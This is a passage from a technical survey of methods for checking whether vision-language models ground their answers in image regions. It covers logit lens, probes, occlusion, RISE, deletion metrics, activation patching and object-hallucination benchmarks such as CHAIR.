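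The same probabilities, kept separate for each patch, form a map. On a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, LLaVA's maps had a mean overlap of 54.3% with the outlines, compared with 39.3% for its raw attention. But a method that used only LLaVA's CLIP image encoder reached 53.6%, so most of this localisation may come from the encoder rather than the language model.

Jiang and colleagues then edited the hidden states. They took a vector $t$ for an object's name from the language model and subtracted it from every image token that pointed partly in its direction:

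$$h'=h-\alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

With $\alpha=1$, this removes the component along $t$. The experiments used larger values, 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, which reverse the component's sign, so a component of 2 becomes −1 in InstructBLIP and −5 in LLaVA. The edit removed 83% of invented objects from InstructBLIP's captions and 86% from LLaVA's, but only 16% and 7% of real objects.

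These hidden states do affect what the model writes, at least for invented objects. Most real objects stayed in the caption even after the edit had reversed the component with their name. LLaVA's edit came at layer 19 of 32, so the text tokens could already have picked up image information in earlier layers. InstructBLIP's edit came at layer 1, too early for that explanation, so other directions probably held enough information to name the object. Jiang and colleagues' choice of settings may also explain part of the gap between real and invented objects, since they ruled out any that reduced the number of correctly named objects while removing invented ones.

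### When the word fits the picture but not the object

If a model says that a woman's hair is green when only her jacket is, a logit lens check still passes the answer because something in the picture is green. In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed vector for each word with the hidden states of the answer itself, which also contain information from the question. Their method, ContextualLens, averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer, computes the cosine similarity between this average and each image token at another layer, and uses the highest similarity as the answer's score.

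They tested it on HQH, a benchmark that sorts questions by the kind of error they invite. These are the mean average precision scores for Qwen2-VL-7B, with 250 test questions in each row:

| Question type | Random ranking | Logit lens | Answer probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
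| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Spatial relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

The logit lens was close to random for attributes, comparisons and relations, as expected. ContextualLens did best on everything except counting, where no patch matches the word "two". For a picture of people, it gave the answers "3" and "2" nearly equal scores of 0.891 and 0.892. Results were weaker on the other model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL, where ContextualLens beat the answer's own probability on three question types, tied on one and lost on three.

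Choosing the layers required labelled examples, so Phukan and colleagues repeated the selection for InternLM without examples of the question type being tested. Scores changed by at most 0.015, except on questions about text in the image, where the score fell from 0.772 to 0.744.

ContextualLens can also return the box whose averaged image tokens best match the answer. For questions about a brown doll and a brown pillow, it matched "brown" to different patches. This is good localisation, but it could happen even if the model did not use those patches to answer. The hidden state for "brown" carries information about "doll" from the question, which alone might make it resemble the doll's patches even if the model had guessed the colour.

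### CLIP's image vector as a sum

For CLIP, researchers can do better than compare vectors, because its image vector is literally a sum. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and each attention head's output is itself a sum over image tokens. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the part of the image vector that comes from attention as

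$$\sum_{\ell,h,i}c_i^{(\ell,h)},\qquad c_i^{(\ell,h)}=a_i^{(\ell,h)}\,P\,W_{VO}^{(\ell,h)}\,z_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

Here $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention from the image's summary token to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $z_i^{(\ell-1)}$ is token $i$'s embedding. The two matrices convert this embedding into CLIP's final space. The dot product of each term with the vector for "a photo of a dog" is that term's share of the score before rescaling. If the shares from the dog's patches add up to 0.15 out of 0.24, those positions directly contributed most of the score.

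To find out which parts of CLIP ViT-L mattered, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of different parts with their averages over many images. Doing this to every non-attention layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Nearly all the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

An algorithm called TextSpan then labelled each head. From a pool of 3,498 image descriptions, it chose the one whose direction explained the most variation in the head's output, removed that direction, and repeated the search. Many heads had no single theme, but some heads' descriptions were all about one subject, such as colours, the number of objects, shapes, places or letters.

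Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to test what the models rely on. In the Waterbirds dataset, land birds and water birds appear against backgrounds of land or water, and models tend to classify the bird by its background. Replacing the outputs of the heads labelled as location-related raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L. Replacing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so choosing heads by label accounts for much of the gain, but perhaps not all. In the larger ViT-H, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

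This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the sum is what the model actually computes and the researchers changed it. But the method counts only what each token contributes directly in the late layers, and by then the token at the bird's position may contain information about the water.

*Head Pursuit* (2025) applies a related decomposition to generative models and finds that changing a few heads alters the text in targeted ways. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) re-examines CLIP's late heads and finds that some have roles spread over several components, which a single label would miss. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that other researchers have also found late heads that read letters. Such a head could raise the score for "dog" because the image contains a sign with that word.

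### Predicting whether an answer is right

A probe can also learn to predict errors directly from answers labeled right or wrong. Mann and colleagues compared this approach with other warning signs in two studies of what they call the VLM Reliability Probe. The first appeared in May 2026 and the second, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in June. Both cover LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

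Over 3,090 questions, the number of separate clusters in the attention map had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness, with a 95% interval of −0.034 to 0.036. The correlation between how scattered the map was and correctness was −0.012. By contrast, agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time.

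The 3,090 questions mix 1,000 yes-or-no questions about objects with 2,000 on counting and position and 90 open-ended ones. A sharp map may be a good sign for one kind of question and irrelevant for another. LLaVA often answered questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?", correctly with scattered attention. Pooling could therefore hide a real relationship. It doesn't explain the result for objects, though, because attention was no better than chance on the object questions alone. These come from the hardest part of POPE, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was:

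| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Attention maps still contained some information about errors. A small neural network that took LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They did not mask random patches for comparison, so part of the drop may come simply from hiding almost a third of the image.

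The probe scores are high but need more support. The test set held a fifth of the 1,000 POPE questions, and Qwen2-VL was right on 87.4% of POPE, so its score of 0.971 may depend on about 25 wrong answers. Neither study compares the probes with random-label or text-only controls, which matters for yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might be asked 1,000 questions, half of them about absent objects, and wrongly answer "yes" to 100 of those and "no" to 20 of the others. A probe that detected only whether the answer was "yes" would then predict errors with an AUROC of 0.64, without any information about the image.

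The reports are also inconsistent. The May study calls its best probe linear and recommends the last layer for LLaVA, but a linear probe on LLaVA's last hidden state reached only 0.620. The June study describes one version of the probe as a small neural network, which may explain the difference. For each of the three models, the June study also lists identical probe scores on POPE and LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the May study lists 0.834 for PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench, while the June study lists 0.738. The June scores for LLaVA-Bench are therefore best ignored. On two other benchmarks, VQA v2 and TextVQA, the probe beat the model's own confidence in only three of six comparisons.

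Mann and colleagues also checked whether the models used what the probe had found. Setting the five most heavily weighted entries of LLaVA's last hidden state to zero lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% on 200 questions, a net loss of four correct answers. Zeroing five random entries had no effect. In the other two models, removing the top ten entries changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The probe may have found a sign of the error rather than its cause, or the models may store the same information in many places. All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by current standards.

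### Mirage Probes

Models sometimes confidently answer questions about an image they were not given. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether hidden states reveal when a model has an image but answers without using it. Nobody can observe this directly, so they ran each question with and without its image. If the two answers matched and were worded similarly, they labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't tell when the image was missing, they labelled the answer with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out ambiguous cases.

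To keep the probe from learning which topics invite guessing, they paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs about the same image with opposite labels. They also trained a text baseline on the words and word pairs in the responses. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is about 50, for linear probes on the hidden states after each layer:

| Training data | Ovis2.5-2B: probe | Ovis2.5-2B: text | Qwen3-VL-32B: probe | Qwen3-VL-32B: text |
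|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0 | 61.9 | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Pairs, MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Pairs, MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| Pairs, all three | 72.2 | 64.9 | 61.2 | 52.2 |
| All labelled answers, all three | 71.4 | 75.7 | 59.0 | 72.8 |

With paired questions, the probes beat the word-count text baseline, so the hidden states contain information that word counts miss. Without pairing, the text baseline won on every benchmark, so a probe's success could easily come from wording alone. The baseline is also a fairly weak control, because the probes mostly read hidden states averaged over the response, and a stronger text classifier might find differences in meaning that word counts can't. Some samples are very small, such as the 18 paired examples for Ovis on MedXpertQA.

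Another version of the probe used the difference between the hidden states with and without the image and reached 98% in one setting. But the run without the image also determines the label, so this probe's input already contains much of the answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the label covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may represent visual content that isn't in the picture and answer from that. They point to VQA-RAD, where the probes did best and the wording of the question made the correct answer less likely on average. But VQA-RAD has short free-form and yes-or-no questions, while the other two datasets are multiple choice, so the format could explain the difference. They present the distinction as a hypothesis, and *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that nobody has validated it causally for answers given with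 an image.

The labels also don't directly measure grounding. A model that would guess "dog" from the question alone may still use the dog's pixels when it has the picture, yet its answer would be labeled mirage-like.

### An error signal without a location

Mann and colleagues describe a case in which PaliGemma answered "no" to "Is the dog wearing a collar?" about a dog with a red collar. The model's attention formed a single tight cluster. The logit lens showed that support for "yes" rose over the first ten layers but had fallen back by layer 14. The hidden-state probe correctly flagged the answer as unreliable.

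The probe gives one score for the whole answer, and its training labels record only whether answers were right. It would therefore give the same warning whether the model had missed the collar, detected it and lost the information later, or relied on patterns from training. A score that predicts a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the collar either, since a model that correctly guessed "yes" from the dog's leash could get the same score. Testing whether the collar's pixels affected the answer requires changing them.

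## Changing the image and watching the answer

A map or a probe can only suggest that a model relied on a dog's collar to answer a question. A researcher can test this by hiding the collar, asking the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. But covering the collar also changes the image in other ways, and the answer can stay the same even if the model originally used the collar.

### Occlusion and RISE

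Let $f(I)$ be the probability that a model gives to its answer for image $I$, with the question held fixed. The simplest intervention, occlusion, covers a region $R$ and measures the drop:

$$\text{score}(R)=f(I)-f(I\setminus R)$$

where $I\setminus R$ is the image with $R$ covered. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.30 when a grey square covers the dog, the dog's score is 0.65. Sliding the square across the picture produces a map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, tested a version with a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-pixel image that makes 21 × 21 = 441 positions, and each needs its own run of the model. The size of the square matters, because one that covers only the dog's ear leaves plenty of dog to recognise.

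Their own method, also called RISE, hides random combinations of regions. It draws a 7 × 7 grid, switches each cell on or off at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and darkens the pixels under the cells that are off. After $N$ such masks, $M_1,\dots,M_N$, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

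A pixel's score on a RISE map is the average probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 whenever the dog is visible and 0.2 otherwise, and half the masks show the dog. A pixel on the dog then scores 0.9. A pixel on the wall scores 0.55, because half the masks that show the wall also show the dog. Scores are therefore informative only relative to other scores on the same map, and the wall's 0.55 doesn't mean that the wall helped.

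RISE doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it has to run the model once for each mask, and Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for another. In a photograph of several sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. RISE also works on captions if $f$ is the probability of the next word given the words so far, so "horse" and "carriage" each get their own map.

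### Insertion and deletion curves

The same paper introduced two scores for testing any map by intervention. Deletion removes pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the probability of the answer. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order. If $I_k$ is the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the image and $I_\emptyset$ is the blank picture, the scores are the areas under the two curves:

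$$\mu_{\text{del}}=\int_0^1 f(I\setminus I_k)\,dk,\qquad \mu_{\text{ins}}=\int_0^1 f(I_\emptyset\cup I_k)\,dk$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose a researcher measures the probability after removing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. If the map ranks the dog's pixels first, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the curve would be about 0.23. If it ranks them late, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, with an area of 0.60. For one classifier on ImageNet, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 and 0.662 for the sliding square.

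These scores depend partly on the shape of the map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply concentrated maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. The paper favors deletion because it starts with the real photograph and stays close to it for the first few steps, while insertion starts with a picture unlike anything the model normally processes.

Both scores also evaluate the map, not the model's grounding. If the model guessed "dog" from a water bowl, a map that highlights the bowl gets an excellent deletion score. To test grounding, a researcher has to delete the region that a person marked as the dog.

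### Necessity and sufficiency

A region is necessary if removing it changes the answer while everything else stays. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer when shown that region alone. The two can come apart completely. Take a photograph with one dog on the left and one on the right, and a model that recognises both and uses nothing else:

| Visible | "Is there a dog?" | "Are there two dogs?" |
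|---|---|---|
| Both dogs | Yes | Yes |
| Left dog only | Yes | No |
| Right dog only | Yes | No |
| Neither dog | No | No |

If an image shows two dogs, either one is enough for a "yes" to "Is there a dog?", so each is sufficient but not necessary. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) calls this a "sufficient but unnecessary cause". A "yes" to "Are there two dogs?" requires both, so each dog is necessary but not sufficient.

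Occlusion with a square the size of one dog gives both dogs a score of zero on the first question, as if the model had ignored them. RISE does better because some of its masks hide both dogs. If each dog is visible in half the masks, independently of the other, a pixel on a dog scores 1 and a pixel on the wall scores 0.75. Testing for sufficiency can also mislead, because a model that relied only on the left dog in the full picture might still answer "yes" when shown only the right one.

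### What a grey box adds to the picture

Photographs in training data rarely contain large grey rectangles, so an answer may change because the edited picture is unusual. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed image classifiers towards unrelated classes and made it harder for them to use the parts still visible. Explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the results of many maskings, also became indistinguishable from random ones.

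The shape of a hole can also reveal what was removed, as when deleting exactly a dog's pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the outlines of removed regions carried enough information about the image's class to distort the results of deletion tests. The paper introduced ROAD, a test that fills holes in a way that reduces this leak. Even so, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing a map before the test usually lowered the classifier's accuracy further, which normally counts in the map's favour. Smoothing adds no information about the model, so the improvement came from the shape of the holes.

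Blurring avoids hard edges, but it leaves colours and rough outlines. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They used blur for insertion because a classifier might mistake an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon. With transformers, researchers can instead drop the image tokens for the hidden region before the encoder processes them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found this much less disruptive than blacking out the pixels.

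Inpainting uses an image generator to fill the hole with plausible background. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, built this into three attribution methods and improved all three. *What Do They See?* (2026) applies it to road scenes, making one edited copy of each scene for every object in it. But a generator may paint in something that affects the answer, or alter parts of the picture outside the hole. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checked for this by remaking all its edited pictures with a different type of generator. Its main pattern held across 19 models, which still depended more than people did on large, central and visually striking objects.

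Replacing an object gives the model positive evidence that the original is gone. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) replaces objects with others that rarely appear in such scenes, although its edits can leave unnatural seams or disturb nearby objects. For questions about left and right, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips the whole photograph instead of editing objects, which reverses the correct answer and keeps the scene natural.

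A matched random control measures how much of the effect comes from damage in general, whatever the fill. For example, *Decompose, Look, and Reason* adds a small module called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B. The grounder attends to the picture and passes 32 vectors to the language model before each step of written reasoning. In the V* Bench result described earlier, masking the grounder's most attended regions lowered accuracy by 47 points, while masking random regions lowered it by 6, so damage in general explains little of the larger drop. A stricter control would also match the shape of the masked area, because a compact block hides a small object better than the same area scattered over the picture.

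Attended regions don't always matter this much. *AIM-CoT* (2025) masked up to 50 of the most attended regions in four other models, and average accuracy fell by only 0.73% on one science benchmark and 0.55% on another. V* Bench questions are about small details that can seldom be inferred from the rest of the picture, whereas the text of science questions often contains much of what a model needs. Training also rewarded the grounder for attention that led to correct answers, so its attention is more closely connected to its output than ordinary attention is.

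### When the object goes and the answer stays

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) used several of these edits on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. They first deleted image tokens at random before the tokens reached the language model. Deleting 75% of them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Two larger models showed no steady decline, and both did slightly better with a quarter of their image tokens deleted.

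That result reveals less about the photograph than it seems to, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches by this stage, and the remaining quarter can still represent much of the picture. Blacking out 75% of the image itself, before encoding, lowered the same two models' scores by 18 points each, to 77% and 76%. Both scores were still far above the 50% the models got with no image.

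For a more specific test, Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and edited the object in question. They blacked out its exact pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The percentages of "yes" answers were:

| Model | Original | Object masked | Box masked | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
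| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | not reported |

With the object masked, the models still answered "yes" in 67% to 94% of cases. Lan and colleagues conclude that the surrounding scene may be enough to sustain the answer. The silhouette may also explain it, since a person who saw a black shape like a baseball glove on a player's hand might say "yes" too. Covering the whole box around the object removes the silhouette and lowers the rate of "yes" answers for every model, but it also removes nearby context, so it can't show how much the silhouette and the context each contributed.

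Replacing the object separates the effect of the scene from that of the silhouette better than masking does, because the scene stays and the silhouette usually goes. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 94% of the time when the object was masked but 34% when it was replaced, so the scene alone can't account for most of its "yes" answers to masked pictures. It probably inferred a hidden object from the black shape, or defaulted to "yes" unless something contradicted it. LLaVA-1.5 dropped only from 87% to 63%, which suggests that it relied more on context or failed to recognise the new object. The ideal rate of zero assumes that the edit removed every example of the object, since "yes" would still be correct if, for instance, a second glove appeared elsewhere in the photograph.

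Although the models often kept answering "yes", the object's pixels had contributed to their answers on the original photographs. Lan and colleagues also measured the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and this margin shrank after every edit. The rest of the picture was often enough to keep the answer at "yes". Without any image, the margin was close to zero, so wording alone doesn't explain the persistent "yes". The lack of an alternative doesn't explain it either, because when the models could choose "unknown", none did so in more than 9% of cases with three quarters of the picture blacked out.

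Removing part of an object is a harder test because the rest of the object strongly predicts the missing part. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed parts of objects from real photographs and found that models often described the missing part as visible. In one open model, the hidden states were a better indicator than the answers of whether a photograph had been edited. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the change that the answers did not reflect.

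### Showing strips of the image alone

*AnswerMap*, from September 2026, tests sufficiency where occlusion tests necessity. It cuts a picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip by itself, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. For each strip it compares the logits of the two answers:

$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}},\qquad M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

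The score $M_{ij}$ of a cell is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and its column. If the dog's row gets 0.9 and its column 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.72, and a cell in the same row whose column gets 0.1 scores 0.09. An 8 × 8 map therefore takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for occlusion. Because the method uses only the probabilities of two words, it also ran on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol through the company's API. However, scoring whole rows and columns instead of single cells causes errors when there are two dogs in opposite corners. Both their rows and both their columns get high scores, so the map also gives high scores to the two corners with no dog.

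In one of the paper's two tests of the map, the agreement test, the model points at the object a phrase describes. The AUC is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing this point above a random cell. For Qwen3-VL-4B on 800 phrases from RefCOCOg, the 8 × 8 map scored 0.82, and a version that multiplies a 3 × 3 map by a 5 × 5 map, also with 16 queries, scored 0.85. Occlusion scored 0.65, and attention at its best layer scored 0.38, below chance (0.5). Attention did better in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, at 0.63. A map made from a blank picture scored exactly 0.5, so the locations do not come from the phrase's wording.

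The deletion test uses questions that the model answered correctly. It turns the eight highest-scoring cells grey, an eighth of the picture, and asks again. These are the percentages of answers that changed:

| Region removed | TextVQA (text in photographs) | GQA (objects and relations) |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
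| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The map finds regions that the answers depend on, but its lead over occlusion is small. On TextVQA, the lead shrank to less than one point in each of the three other models tested. The map's main advantage over occlusion in this test is therefore that it needs fewer queries.

A strip query also differs from the original question. To answer "What does the sign say?", a model must find the sign in a full scene and read it. To answer the strip query, it only has to judge whether the sign is in a band cut off from its surroundings. The paper argues that reliance on the image is "guaranteed by construction", since only the pixels distinguish one strip from another. That is true of the map, but the model may still have answered the original question from its wording. Only the deletion test provides evidence about that, because it repeats the original question.

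Deletion can also change an answer that was never grounded. On POPE, the highest value in the map separated "yes" answers about real objects from those about invented ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Deleting the map's region changed 41.0% of the answers about real objects and 69.5% of the answers about invented ones, while deleting random regions changed 1.4% and 11.2%. If a plate led a model to report a fork that isn't there, hiding the plate can remove the fork from its answer. A changed answer shows that the model relied on the region, but someone still has to check that the region contains the object.

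### When the question already gives the answer away

In the tennis-racket example at the start, deleting the racket barely affected the model's confidence. Ky and colleagues use such cases to argue against deletion scores. Suppose either the picture or the question is enough by itself, so the model's confidence stays at 1 however the picture is altered. Then even a map that marks exactly the right pixels gets a deletion score of 1, the worst possible, and every map, including a random one, gets an insertion score of 1, the best possible. When Ky and colleagues ranked the same attribution methods by altering images and then by altering text, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.06.

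Their alternative, Synergistic Faithfulness, alters both. An attribution method ranks the image patches and the words of the question $T$, with $T_k$ for the top-ranked fraction of words. For each $k$, the deletion and insertion terms are

$$\begin{aligned}s_{\text{del}}&=f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k)-f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)-f(I,\,T\setminus T_k)+f(I,\,T)\\ s_{\text{ins}}&=f(I_k,\,T_k)-f(I_k,\,\emptyset)-f(\emptyset,\,T_k)+f(\emptyset,\,\emptyset)\end{aligned}$$

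where $\emptyset$ stands for a blank image or masked text. The final score averages the areas under the two curves. This is the four-term pattern behind Shapley interactions, applied to groups of patches and words so that it needs far fewer runs. On 200 examples its rank correlation with a Shapley calculation on grouped inputs was 0.92, and it took 11 seconds per example instead of 281.

When a map identifies the right region and the right word, the model may need both to be confident (an "and" case), or either one may be enough (an "or" case).

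| How the model uses the inputs | $s_{\text{del}}$ | $s_{\text{ins}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| "And": needs region and word | 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| "Or": either is enough | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Uses the word only | 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

A useless map that marks only irrelevant patches and words scores 0 in every row. A good map therefore scores higher than a useless one when the model combines picture and question, but in the "or" case even a perfect map scores lower. Ky and colleagues raise this same case against deletion, and their score does not solve it. They reduce the problem by using benchmarks designed to make text alone less helpful.

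The new score puts the attribution methods in an unexpected order. AttnLRP came first and attention rollout second. TAM, which had traced the outlines of objects much better than AttnLRP in the localisation test described earlier, scored little better than random. *AnswerMap*'s deletion test covers three of the same entries and disagrees about rollout and TAM:

| Method | Synergistic Faithfulness | TextVQA answers changed by deletion |
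|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | not tested |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 9.5% |
| TAM | 0.081 | 33.2% |
| Random | 0.073 | 8.2% |

The studies used different models and questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. The scores also measure different abilities. Synergistic Faithfulness removes words as well as patches, so a method can raise its score by ranking the words well even if its picture map is poor. AttnLRP and rollout beat random by a statistically significant margin, but the gap between first and last place is small compared with the variation between examples, which has a standard deviation of at least 0.10 for every method. Someone choosing a picture map to check one answer would learn more from deleting the marked region in that picture than from these rankings.

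### Changing values inside the model

Researchers can also leave the image unchanged and intervene on the model's attention. Attention knockout, used earlier to test individual heads, prevents chosen tokens from attending to others. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that the F1 score of the model's descriptions fell to 0.4 when the generated words could not attend to the image, and that the model failed completely when the tokens of the user's request could not. The request tokens had therefore collected information about the whole image and passed it on.

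Such relays make it hard to interpret an answer that stays the same after a cut. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out that tokens between the question and the answer can still carry the question's content forward after a researcher cuts the direct link. Relays may also explain why two studies found that models use an object's information at different depths. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) blocked the last token from attending to the object's tokens, which hurt identification when done in the middle to late layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* blocked every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens, and in LLaVA this did damage in the early to middle layers. In the first experiment, question words could still collect the object's information early and relay it to the last token, but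 the second experiment blocked that route. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) also notes that knockout measures how sensitive a model is to losing direct access, not how often it normally uses that access.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, applied activation patching to photographs of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. One question asked for the colour of the strawberry in the picture, and another asked what colour strawberries usually are. With $\Delta$ for the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", the effect of copying one component from a source run into a target run is

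$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 for the question about the usual colour and −4 for the question about the picture. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises the second value from −4 to −1, then $R$ is 3/6, or 0.5, which means the head transfers half the difference. Lietzow and colleagues treat patching as a test of sufficiency. To test necessity, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero.

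Across five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, patching singled out 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads. Zeroing the heads that promoted the switch changed 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but it changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that visual grounding is the default and that prior knowledge needs a small set of heads to override it.

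The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by comparing two questions about the same picture. This would miss heads that carry the visible colour regardless of the question, so zeroing the selected heads would leave those intact. When they instead compared two differently coloured pictures under one question, zeroing the resulting heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture, so in some models reading the colour also depends on particular heads. The result does not conflict with the "yes" answers about masked gloves, because a black patch shows no alternative to a glove, whereas a blue strawberry clearly shows a colour other than red.

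Patching at the last token shows which components determine an answer, but not which part of the image supplied the information. To find that part, researchers patch image tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) replaced the hidden states of the whole sequence for an image of a recoloured object with those for an image of the object in its usual colour, and answers changed from the recoloured object's colour to the usual one. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) replaced the image with plain grey, kept the question the same, and tested whether restoring selected components from the original run brought back the correct answer.

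*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) found that the image tokens with a large effect on the answer often lay outside the target region. The model could have relied on context, or the encoder could have moved information about the object into tokens elsewhere, in which case the answer was grounded after all. Editing the dog's pixels before encoding and then restoring the original tokens one at a time can distinguish these explanations. If the edit changes the answer and restoring a token from the sofa region changes it back, that token contained information about the dog.

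## Benchmarks for object hallucination

Benchmarks for object hallucination measure how often a model reports objects that aren't there, across many photographs. They need only the model's answers, so they also work on closed models. A score doesn't show whether an answer depends on a particular region, as editing the photograph can, but the kinds of error a model makes can show that it is using the scene to guess which objects are present.

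### Counting invented objects in captions

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks captions of photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people marked 80 kinds of object. It searches each caption for the names of those objects and their synonyms. If a caption names an object that nobody marked in the picture, CHAIR counts it as invented. It produces two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects named}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

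Suppose a model writes "A dog sleeps on a sofa next to a cushion, with a bowl and a cup on the floor", and annotators marked a dog, a sofa and a bowl in the image. CHAIR counts four objects, one of which, the cup, is invented, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/4, or 25%. If this is the only caption scored, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 100%. The cushion doesn't count because it isn't one of the 80 categories, so a model could invent a cushion in every picture without affecting either score.

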